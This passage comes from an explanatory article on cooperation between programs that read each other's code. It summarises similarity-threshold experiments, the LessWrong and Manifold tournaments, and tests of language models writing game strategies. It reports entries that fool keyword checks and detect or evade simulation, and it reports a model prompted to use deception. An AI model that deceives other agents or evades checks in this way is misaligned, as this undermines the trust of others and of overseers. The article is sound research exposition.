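A player might also be able to fake similarity. Suppose both players try to make the policies look identical, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. If an attempt succeeds, the other player's policy receives a 0. Otherwise it receives the difference plus uniform noise. If Rose keeps her threshold of 1, Bill gets 2 by doing the same and 3s by always defecting, so defecting is better for him when s exceeds 2/3. The same limit applies to CliqueBot's rate of false matches when there are no false alarms. Here a higher error rate does harm that the players can't undo by changing their thresholds.

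Errors needn't hurt the player who makes them. Suppose Rose's policy always recognises a copy of itself, but Bill's mistakes a copy for a different policy 5% of the time. The pair is still an equilibrium, and Bill averages 2.05 to Rose's 1.85 despite having worse information.

### How different the policies may be

In a cooperative equilibrium with uniform noise, the two policies are identical, but they respond gradually to differences. CliqueBot defects against a copy of itself with one extra space, whereas policies with thresholds of 1 and 0.9 still cooperate against each other 90% and 80% of the time, respectively.

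But the number doesn't indicate whether an unfamiliar opponent would cooperate. Rose's and Bill's policies therefore tolerate errors well but have little diversity robustness. Both defect even against a policy that always cooperates, because that policy is equivalent to one with an infinite threshold, which in this model makes it infinitely different from any policy with a finite threshold.

How much diversity the players can tolerate depends on how difference is measured. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for two players: any pair of strategies that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs is an equilibrium outcome under some measure. The proof uses a measure that is 0 for the two agreed policies and 1 if either player deviates. This generalizes CliqueBot's comparison, since the two agreed policies can differ from each other.

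More natural measures allow fewer outcomes. Suppose the measure treats both players alike, no policy looks more similar to Rose's than a copy of it, and a player can look as different as possible from his opponent whatever action he wants to take. Then, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an equilibrium gives both players the same payoff unless another equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. The main idea of the proof is that a player who gets less than his opponent could copy the opponent's policy. The result rules out some outcomes that full access to each other's text allows, such as one program always cooperating while the other does so only 60% of the time.

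### Training neural networks to use the number

A threshold is easy to choose by hand. To test whether players could learn to cooperate in a more complicated setting, Oesterheld and colleagues built a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating and defecting are difficult. An action is a function that turns ten input numbers into three output numbers. One fixed function represents full cooperation and another full defection, and payoffs depend on how close each player's function is to each of these. Compared with full defection, full cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 5. Each player gets −1 if both cooperate fully and −5 if both defect fully.

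Each policy is a small neural network with about 9,000 parameters. It receives the ten inputs and the measured difference. The researchers measure the difference by averaging the distance between the two networks' outputs on 50 test cases and adding an error between 0 and 0.1. Two networks with quite different parameters therefore count as similar if they give similar outputs.

The networks learn in turns, each adjusting its parameters to raise its own payoff while the other stays fixed. Each of the 1,000 rounds includes up to 1,000 small adjustments per network, and a network keeps only those that don't lower its payoff.

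Starting from random parameters, the networks ended at or near mutual defection. In all 26 runs, at least one player got less than −5, and the average payoff was −5.26. Defecting is the best reply to an opponent that ignores similarity, so a network gains nothing by responding to similarity unless its opponent already does.

Before pairing the two networks, the researchers therefore trained each one separately to do well against a copy of itself and against randomly generated networks, with no noise in the measured difference. The best response is to cooperate with the copy and defect against the random networks. In all 28 runs, this training produced a policy that cooperates when the measured difference is small and moves towards defection as the difference grows.

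The pretrained networks then learned against each other as before. In 26 of the 28 runs they settled on partial cooperation, and both players did better than under mutual defection. The average payoff over all 28 runs was −2.77, about 56% of the way from mutual defection to full cooperation. The results varied a lot between runs, and in the weakest of the 26 cooperative runs one player got only −4.85. The two players' payoffs were usually almost equal, differing by 0.04 on average.

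To check whether the networks had reached an equilibrium, the researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each one. In 25 of the 26 successful runs, none of the changes raised the changed network's payoff, and in the remaining run three did. Before the networks learned against each other, almost half of such changes had raised it. The test covers only small changes, so a very different network might still exploit one of these networks.

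Another learning method, LOLA ("learning with opponent-learning awareness"), worked less reliably. In LOLA, a network takes into account how its own change will affect what the opponent learns next. The researchers tried 128 settings without pretraining and repeated the promising ones 20 times each. With the most successful setting, both players ended up better off than under mutual defection in 12 of the 20 runs, but they stayed better off throughout the last 5,000 steps in only five of those.

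### Why the networks lose some of their cooperation

After pretraining, the networks cooperate almost fully, but they quickly unlearn some of this cooperation when each is trained to maximize its own payoff. Oesterheld and colleagues suspect that some pretrained networks react too weakly to differences. A copy is easy to tell apart from a random network, but harder to tell apart from a trained network that cooperates slightly less.

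They also analyse a simpler policy with a similar shape. It always cooperates at a measured difference of 0, and its probability of cooperating falls in a straight line until it reaches 0 at a difference of a. The real difference between two policies is the average gap between their probabilities of cooperating, taken over all possible measured differences from 0 to K. The error is between 0 and ε, with ε smaller than both a and K. Two copies of the policy are in equilibrium if

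```
1 + aK/ε ≤ b
```

where the 1 is the cost of cooperating.

A smaller a makes the condition easier to satisfy, because the policy then reacts more strongly to differences, but a smaller error makes it harder. When two copies meet, the measured difference is between 0 and ε, so Bill can defect more often in that range and leave the rest of his policy unchanged. If the range is narrow, this hardly affects the average gap, which also includes many situations that never come up, so Rose's policy barely responds. With b = 3, a = 0.2 and K = 1, the copies are in equilibrium if ε is 0.1 but not if it is 0.05.

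### Giving similarity scores to language models

The follow-up *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports experiments in which large language models receive similarity scores. Their responses varied drastically. The data used to compute the score had little or no effect on how much the models cooperated. When models judged similarity themselves after reading another model's reasoning, they systematically rated the other model as highly similar to themselves. If they also do this for models that defect, the rating can't deter defection.

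### Eight programs that read each other exactly

Duclaux and colleagues varied how much a program learns about its opponent but kept the set of programs fixed. Their payoffs are those of the exchange game. The set includes CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and its mirror image CupodBot. The other four programs run their opponent against simple test programs:

- *TitForTatBot* runs the opponent against CooperateBot and copies the result.
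- *DBot* runs the opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite.
- *OBot* cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot.
- *EBot* defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Otherwise it cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a third test program, which simulates its own opponent.

With exact reading, mutual defection is an equilibrium, and so are many combinations in which everyone cooperates. The players may randomise over programs, but in every fully cooperative equilibrium, both choose DupocBot with probability at least 1/9. For example, both can choose CooperateBot two thirds of the time and DupocBot one third of the time. A player who switches to DefectBot then gets 3 against CooperateBot and 0 against DupocBot, for an average of 2, the same as before switching. In another equilibrium, the players randomise over CooperateBot,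 OBot and EBot, and both cooperate in 11 out of 18 games.

Duclaux and colleagues simulated *replicator dynamics* to see which equilibrium a population would reach. In this model, programs meet at random, and a program becomes more common while it earns more than average. All 1,000 random starting populations ended in full cooperation. In 955 of them, CooperateBot, DupocBot and TitForTatBot all survived, so diverse programs can cooperate stably if some of them punish defectors.

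### Beliefs and a level of caution

In the experiments with partial transparency, each of the eight programs receives a belief about its opponent and applies the same threshold rule as the belief-based DupocBot. It cooperates if, under this belief, the probability that the opponent is a program it would knowingly cooperate with is at least α, the *caution level*.

The beliefs come from a transparency map, which gives more probability to programs that are close to the real opponent. If d is the distance between the real opponent and another program, that program's probability is proportional to

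```
exp(−d/T)
```

T controls how uncertain the belief about the opponent is. As T approaches 0, the probability assigned to the actual opponent approaches 1, and as T grows, all eight programs become equally likely.

The researchers measured the distance between programs in two ways. The *behavioural* distance is the number of opponents, out of eight, that two programs treat differently. The *syntactic* distance treats each program's code as a tree and is the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, relative to the size of the larger tree. DefectBot and OBot have very different code, but with exact reading they act differently against only one opponent, CooperateBot, with which OBot cooperates. DupocBot and CupodBot have nearly the same code but treat two opponents differently.

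A given T blurs the two kinds of belief by different amounts, so the researchers put them on a common scale. They choose an opponent at random and then draw one program from the belief about that opponent. The *transparency* is the fraction of the uncertainty about the opponent that this draw removes on average:

```
transparency = 1 − (uncertainty left after the draw) / (uncertainty before the draw)
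```

Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 means the draw provides about 1.4 bits.

### How much transparency cooperation needs

Duclaux and colleagues increased transparency from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01 and computed all the equilibria at each step. The table shows the lowest transparency at which a fully cooperative equilibrium exists.

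| Caution level α | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more transparency to cooperate. At α = 1, a program defects if it gives any probability to an opponent it wouldn't cooperate with, so it must identify its opponent exactly to cooperate. Syntactic signals allow cooperation earlier than behavioural signals at the lower caution levels, but later at α = 0.8 and 0.9.

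The change at the threshold is abrupt. With behavioural signals and α = 0.8, both players defect in every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears and every simulated population reaches it, although mutual defection remains an equilibrium.

The paper's table of outcomes and distance formula let us reconstruct what happens at 0.48. The belief about TitForTatBot is then roughly 65% TitForTatBot, 11% DupocBot, 11% EBot and 4% CooperateBot, with the rest spread over the other programs. DupocBot would cooperate with TitForTatBot, its own copy and CooperateBot. Their probabilities add up to just over 80%, so DupocBot cooperates. At 0.47 they add up to just under 80%, so DupocBot defects against TitForTatBot and gets 3, which is enough to break the equilibrium between two TitForTatBots.

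At a transparency of 0.48, DupocBot doesn't yet cooperate with its own copy. It assigns about 73% probability to programs it would cooperate with, and reaches the 80% it needs at a transparency of about 0.58. The first cooperative equilibrium therefore depends on TitForTatBot, which OBot exploits when both read exactly. With blurred beliefs, TitForTatBot assigns a 25% probability to OBot being DefectBot. That leaves only 75% for acceptable programs, so TitForTatBot defects and OBot can't exploit it. OBot can exploit TitForTatBot again once transparency reaches about 0.68, but by then two DupocBots cooperate.

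### Populations that never settle

Below the threshold, almost all simulated populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred with behavioural signals, at transparencies of 0.03 with α = 0.7, 0.13 to 0.15 with α = 0.8, and 0.34 to 0.37 with α = 0.9. In these cases there are two additional equilibria, one with mutual cooperation in a sixth of games and the other in a third, but no population settled on either. Instead, the shares of CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot rose and fell in cycles, and on average both programs cooperated in about 20% of games.

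Cooperation can therefore exist in a population without being stable. Researchers have found something similar with *tags*, visible marks that don't depend on how an individual behaves. As Oesterheld and colleagues explain, a group that shares a tag may happen to cooperate and spread, until defectors with the same tag take over. By then, a new cooperative group may have formed under another tag. If two players can choose their tags and policies freely, they always defect in equilibrium, because each can switch to defecting without changing its tag.

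### An open question about proof length

Two of the outcomes behind these results depend on an assumption about what DupocBot can prove. When DBot meets DupocBot, it runs DupocBot against DefectBot. DupocBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so it defects, and DBot therefore cooperates with DupocBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot must prove that DBot will cooperate. This requires proving, within the same length limit k, that its own search against DefectBot fails.

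Nobody knows whether such a short proof exists. Duclaux and colleagues show that finding one would answer the open question in logic of whether, roughly, a system like Peano Arithmetic can prove in about n symbols that it contains no contradiction of length n or less. The outcome of DupocBot against EBot depends on the same kind of proof. The main results assume that DupocBot doesn't find these proofs, so it defects against both DBot and EBot while they cooperate with it.

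If DupocBot does find these proofs, it and each of these programs cooperate with each other. This changes little with exact reading: 959 of 1,000 simulated populations still reached full cooperation, and the other 41 were still defecting when the simulation ended. It matters more under partial transparency. Full cooperation is still an equilibrium at high transparency, but at the higher caution levels it is also an equilibrium in some ranges of low transparency, though not in between. The finding that each caution level has a single threshold therefore depends on an unproved assumption about proof length.

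### How much safety a threshold provides

A threshold tolerates some error, unlike an exact comparison or a proof about a single text. With α = 0.8, a program can cooperate even if it assigns up to a fifth of its probability to opponents it would defect against. A similarity threshold of 1 covers the whole range of the uniform noise.

But the two studies test this margin against different kinds of imperfect reading. In the similarity model, the errors are random, so a player who moves slightly towards defection makes his opponent slightly more likely to defect. In the other study, the beliefs have no random errors, so a player whose program defects but keeps the opponent's total above α would never be punished, just as Bill, with his threshold of 0.4, was never punished without noise.

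The players in the experiment have few opportunities to exploit the margin in this way, because they choose from only eight programs and can't write one that is just similar enough to pass. But suppose the set also included a program that acts like DupocBot except that it defects against DupocBot. When two DupocBots meet, each would assign some of its belief to the new program, which lowers the total that counts towards cooperation. They could then stop cooperating unless T is reduced. Duclaux and colleagues did try other sets of programs, including one with a program that defects only against DupocBot. Cooperation was largely unaffected, with 97.5% of populations still reaching it, but all of those tests used exact reading.

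The transparency scale also understates what a program could learn, because it measures the information in one random draw from the belief, while a program receives the whole belief. With behavioural signals, the eight beliefs are all different at any transparency above 0, so a program written with knowledge of the map could identify the opponent from the belief. A version of CliqueBot could be written to cooperate only when it receives the belief that its own copy would produce. As long as no other program produced the same belief, two such programs would be in equilibrium even at a transparency of 0.01. The transparency thresholds in the table therefore apply to these programs when they use a caution level, not to cooperation in general.

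## Tournaments of submitted programs and laboratory experiments with people

Duclaux and colleagues chose all eight programs in their experiment themselves. When strangers write the programs, some contain mistakes and others are designed to exploit them. Users of two websites have held tournaments of programs written by strangers, in which every program received its opponent's exact source code.

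### The LessWrong tournament

*Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (Alex Mennen, 2013) reports on a contest that Mennen ran on the forum LessWrong. Participants submitted 21 programs, and each program played every other one once, with ten seconds to decide. Both players started each game with 1 point. Cooperating took 1 point from a player and gave the opponent 2, so each player ended with 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. A program that crashed or ran out of time lost 1 point, and its opponent gained nothing from it.

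The top three programs ignored their opponent's code and chose at random. The winner, by Margaret Sy, defected 80% of the time. Each pair met only once, so luck greatly affected the scores. To reduce its effect, a participant reran the whole tournament 100 times and averaged the scores.

| Program's author | Official score | Average of 100 reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Quinn | 33 | 37.1 |
| selbram | 34 | 36.2 |
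| Margaret Sy | 39 | 35.0 |
| rpglover64 (a fair coin flip) | 38 | 32.0 |
| Three authors of identical CooperateBots | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 |

Each act of cooperation adds 1 point to the two players' total, so the overall average of about 1.5 points per game means the programs cooperated roughly half the time.

The two programs with the best averages cooperated very little. Quinn's program cooperated with the CooperateBots, but against everyone else it waited nine seconds and then defected. Any opponent that simulated it twice ran out of time and got 0 points instead of 1, which lowered the opponent's score without raising Quinn's. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives* warns that prizes for rank reward such spite and make risky strategies more attractive. A high rank in such a contest is therefore weak evidence that a program would do well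 in equilibrium.

Selbram's program was a MimicBot, which works much like ε-grounded FairBot but also checks that the opponent can reproduce its own source code. Selbram expected it to meet many similar programs and cooperate with them, but in the official run it defected against everyone.

A program named SlappedTogetherAtTheLastMinuteBot cooperated with this opponent anyway, because the opponent's code contained the word "quine". It came last both in the official run and on average. It would also have cooperated with DefectBot, because DefectBot's code did not contain "quine", "eval" or "thread".

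In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld remembered the winner of this tournament as a program that contained the right words and defected. That description fits selbram's program better than Sy's.

### The Manifold tournament

Filan entered a later tournament on Manifold, a site where users bet on future events. The tournament, *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, limited each program to 240 characters of JavaScript. The payoffs were the same as on LessWrong, but each match lasted between 1 and 100 games, so a program could respond to its opponent's earlier moves as well as its opponent's code. Programs were scored on their average points per game in each match.

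Participants submitted 62 programs. The organiser, Isaac King, removed those that crashed or broke the rules, which left 42. Each would have scored 84 if they had all cooperated and 42 if they had all defected. The average score was 59.5, which means the programs cooperated about 42% of the time. DefectBot scored 57 and CooperateBot came last.

Only the winner, by a user called Multicore, scored more than 84. Before each move, it simulated its opponent three times:

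1. It checked what the opponent would do in the current game.
2. It checked what the opponent would do in the next game if the winner defected now.
3. It checked what the opponent would do in the game after that if the winner defected twice.

The winner played tit for tat if the answers were "cooperate, defect, defect" and defected otherwise. It therefore cooperated with a variety of programs that punished defection and exploited those that didn't.

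Some opponents tried to detect whether they were in a simulation by checking the name of the function running them. Multicore avoided detection by writing a separate copy of the tournament's code for running programs, so the simulation looked like the real game.

Betting on the result also made the ranking less reliable, because it led some users to submit programs that cooperated only with a favourite. The winner had four such helpers, none of which Multicore had arranged. Multicore found that the top five would have finished in the same order without them.

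### How a program fooled a keyword check

Several of the public entries show how a keyword check can go wrong. The entries are numbered from 0:

```
entry 9:   r = c.includes("r = 1") ? 1 : 0;
entry 14:  r = h.every((r) => r.o);
entry 15:  r = 1 && h.every((r) => r.o);
entry 16:  r = 1; r = (d === 2) ? 1 : ((d < 14) ? 0 : h.every((r) => r.o))
```

Here `r` is the program's action (1 for cooperation, 0 for defection), `c` is the opponent's text and `d` is its number. The expression with `h.every` is true as long as the opponent has always cooperated.

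Entry 9 cooperates if its opponent's text contains "r = 1". Entry 15's text contains it, and the two cooperate in every game. Entry 14 acts exactly like entry 15 but its text lacks the phrase, so entry 9 defects against it.

Entry 16 begins with the phrase, but its next instruction overwrites the value. It defects against every opponent numbered below 14 except number 2. Against entry 9, it got 3 points per game and entry 9 got 0. Entry 16 finished fourth, while entry 9 scored 55, slightly less than DefectBot.

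Filan thought that keyword checks don't quite make sense, but that simple checks of the text were better than nothing for programs that had to be so short and fast. Entry 9's result doesn't support this, although it comes from only one program.

### Misreading and misjudging

Entry 9 read entry 16's text perfectly but misjudged it, and so made a false match. Only *misreading*, where the text a program reads differs from its opponent's real program, is an observation error in the strict sense.

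Entry 9 could make both false alarms and false matches in either way:

| | Misjudging an exact text | Misreading |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarm** | A cooperative author writes "r=1" without spaces. | The author writes "r = 1", but the link removes the spaces. |
| **False match** | The opponent's text is "r = 1; r = 0;". | A register lists CooperateBot when the opponent is DefectBot. |

The distinction matters because misreading and misjudging have different remedies. A more reliable link prevents misreading but leaves entry 9 just as easy to fool. Better judgement prevents misjudging and also some of the harm from misreading. For example, a program that understood JavaScript would cooperate on reading "r=1" whether the author or the link had left out the spaces. But even a program that judged texts perfectly could not tell from them that the register is out of date.

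An opponent can also exploit a program's misjudgment more reliably than random misreading. If a link occasionally makes a defector look cooperative, the defector succeeds only some of the time. But Entry 9 accepts "r = 1; r = 0;" every time, so the relevant φ is 1 and nothing deters its opponent from defecting.

Programs that run their opponents can also misjudge them. In the LessWrong tournament, nshepperd's program simulated opponents in an environment that handled one of the language's standard functions incorrectly. It therefore crashed whenever an opponent used that function, even though it had the opponent's correct source code.

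### Language models that read and write programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well large language models predict a program's behavior from its code. The models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predicted whether each would cooperate with CooperateBot in all ten rounds.

The most accurate model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time. Replacing all the names in the code with random strings lowered its accuracy only to 84%. Other models' accuracy depended more on the prompt. Mistral Small was right 40% of the time when it answered immediately and 80% when it reasoned step by step. The models did worse on strategies that act at random.

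The small drop in accuracy after the renaming suggests that the better models classify strategies by behaviour rather than wording, which is useful for diversity robustness. But the strategies came from a public library, and nobody had written them to fool a language model. The test also covers only how a strategy treats CooperateBot, so the exploiter that passed the first check for "nice" programs would pass this one too.

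In a second experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote the programs. Two copies of the model played ten rounds, and in each round both submitted a program that then played ten games against the other. Before writing a new program, each copy could study the one its opponent had used in the previous round. The researchers gave each copy one of three goals:

- maximise its own payoff;
- maximise its payoff without deceiving or exploiting the opponent;
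- maximise its payoff, using deception where that helps.

Every type earned its highest average payoff against the type that avoided exploitation, which lost only a moderate amount to the other two. The deceptive type didn't do much better than its opponents, although it made the most attempts to exploit them.

The researchers also used the payoffs to simulate how a population of the three types would evolve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. In the Coin Game, where players collect coins on a grid and hurt the other player by taking coins of that player's colour, the pure payoff maximisers took over.

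This experiment varies the opponents, so it gives indirect evidence about robustness to different opponents. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first round and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they came to rely on simple variants of tit for tat, which can sustain cooperation in a repeated game even if no program reads another.

Neither experiment tests observation robustness. A model that studies its opponent's previous program may be working from outdated code, but the program it submits receives the opponent's current code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner list this perfect transparency among the limitations of their work.

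### People who receive noisy signals

The tournaments and the language-model games vary the opponents but involve no misreading. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) instead varied how reliably people could observe each other, in a laboratory experiment on Bagwell's claim that slight noise destroys the advantage of moving first. Its players chose between two actions and did not submit programs.

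The payoffs, in German marks, have the same structure as in Bagwell's example:

| | Follower plays A | Follower plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays A** | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| **Leader plays B** | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

Bagwell's result therefore predicts that leaders commit to A with perfect observation and play B with any noise.

The main sessions involved 120 economics students, 40 for each level of noise. They played five rounds, and nobody met the same opponent twice. In the noisy sessions, the leader hid a written decision in an envelope and then drew one of 100 numbered chips. The number determined whether the experimenters wrote the true or the false action on the outside. The follower responded to what was written there and could open the envelope only afterwards.

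The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each session committed to A:

| Round | No noise | 1% noise | 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 13 | 7 |
| 2 | 17 | 16 | 10 |
| 3 | 17 | 18 | 9 |
| 4 | 14 | 17 | 11 |
| 5 | 14 | 19 | 14 |

With 10% noise, clearly fewer leaders committed to A at first, but by the fifth round as many did as in the session without noise. Huck and Müller suspect that some leaders in the session without noise switched to B out of boredom. In an extra session with 10% noise and ten rounds, the number of leaders who played A rose from 3 out of 11 in the first round to 9 in each of the last three.

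Noise therefore didn't remove the first-mover advantage once players had some experience. The leaders' final choices are consistent with van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium, in which leaders play A 99% of the time with 1% noise and 90% of the time with 10% noise.

The support is weaker for the followers. In that equilibrium, a follower who reads B should still play A about 49% of the time with 1% noise and 37.5% with 10% noise. Across the noisy rounds, followers who read B played A in only 14 of 102 cases. Many of those cases come from early rounds, when leaders often had played B, and the later rounds provide too few cases for a firm test.

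Huck and Müller offer a simpler explanation, that most followers treated the signal as accurate and leaders learned to expect this. If followers always match the signal, a leader facing 10% noise averages 4.48 marks from A and 3.52 from B, and so earns more by committing to A.

The followers behaved much like a program with a fixed rule, although they were free to ignore the signal and the leaders couldn't see what rule they were using. They had little to gain by ignoring the signal. Even if every leader played A, a follower who did so would earn only 0.16 marks more per round with 10% noise, and less than 0.02 more with 1% noise.
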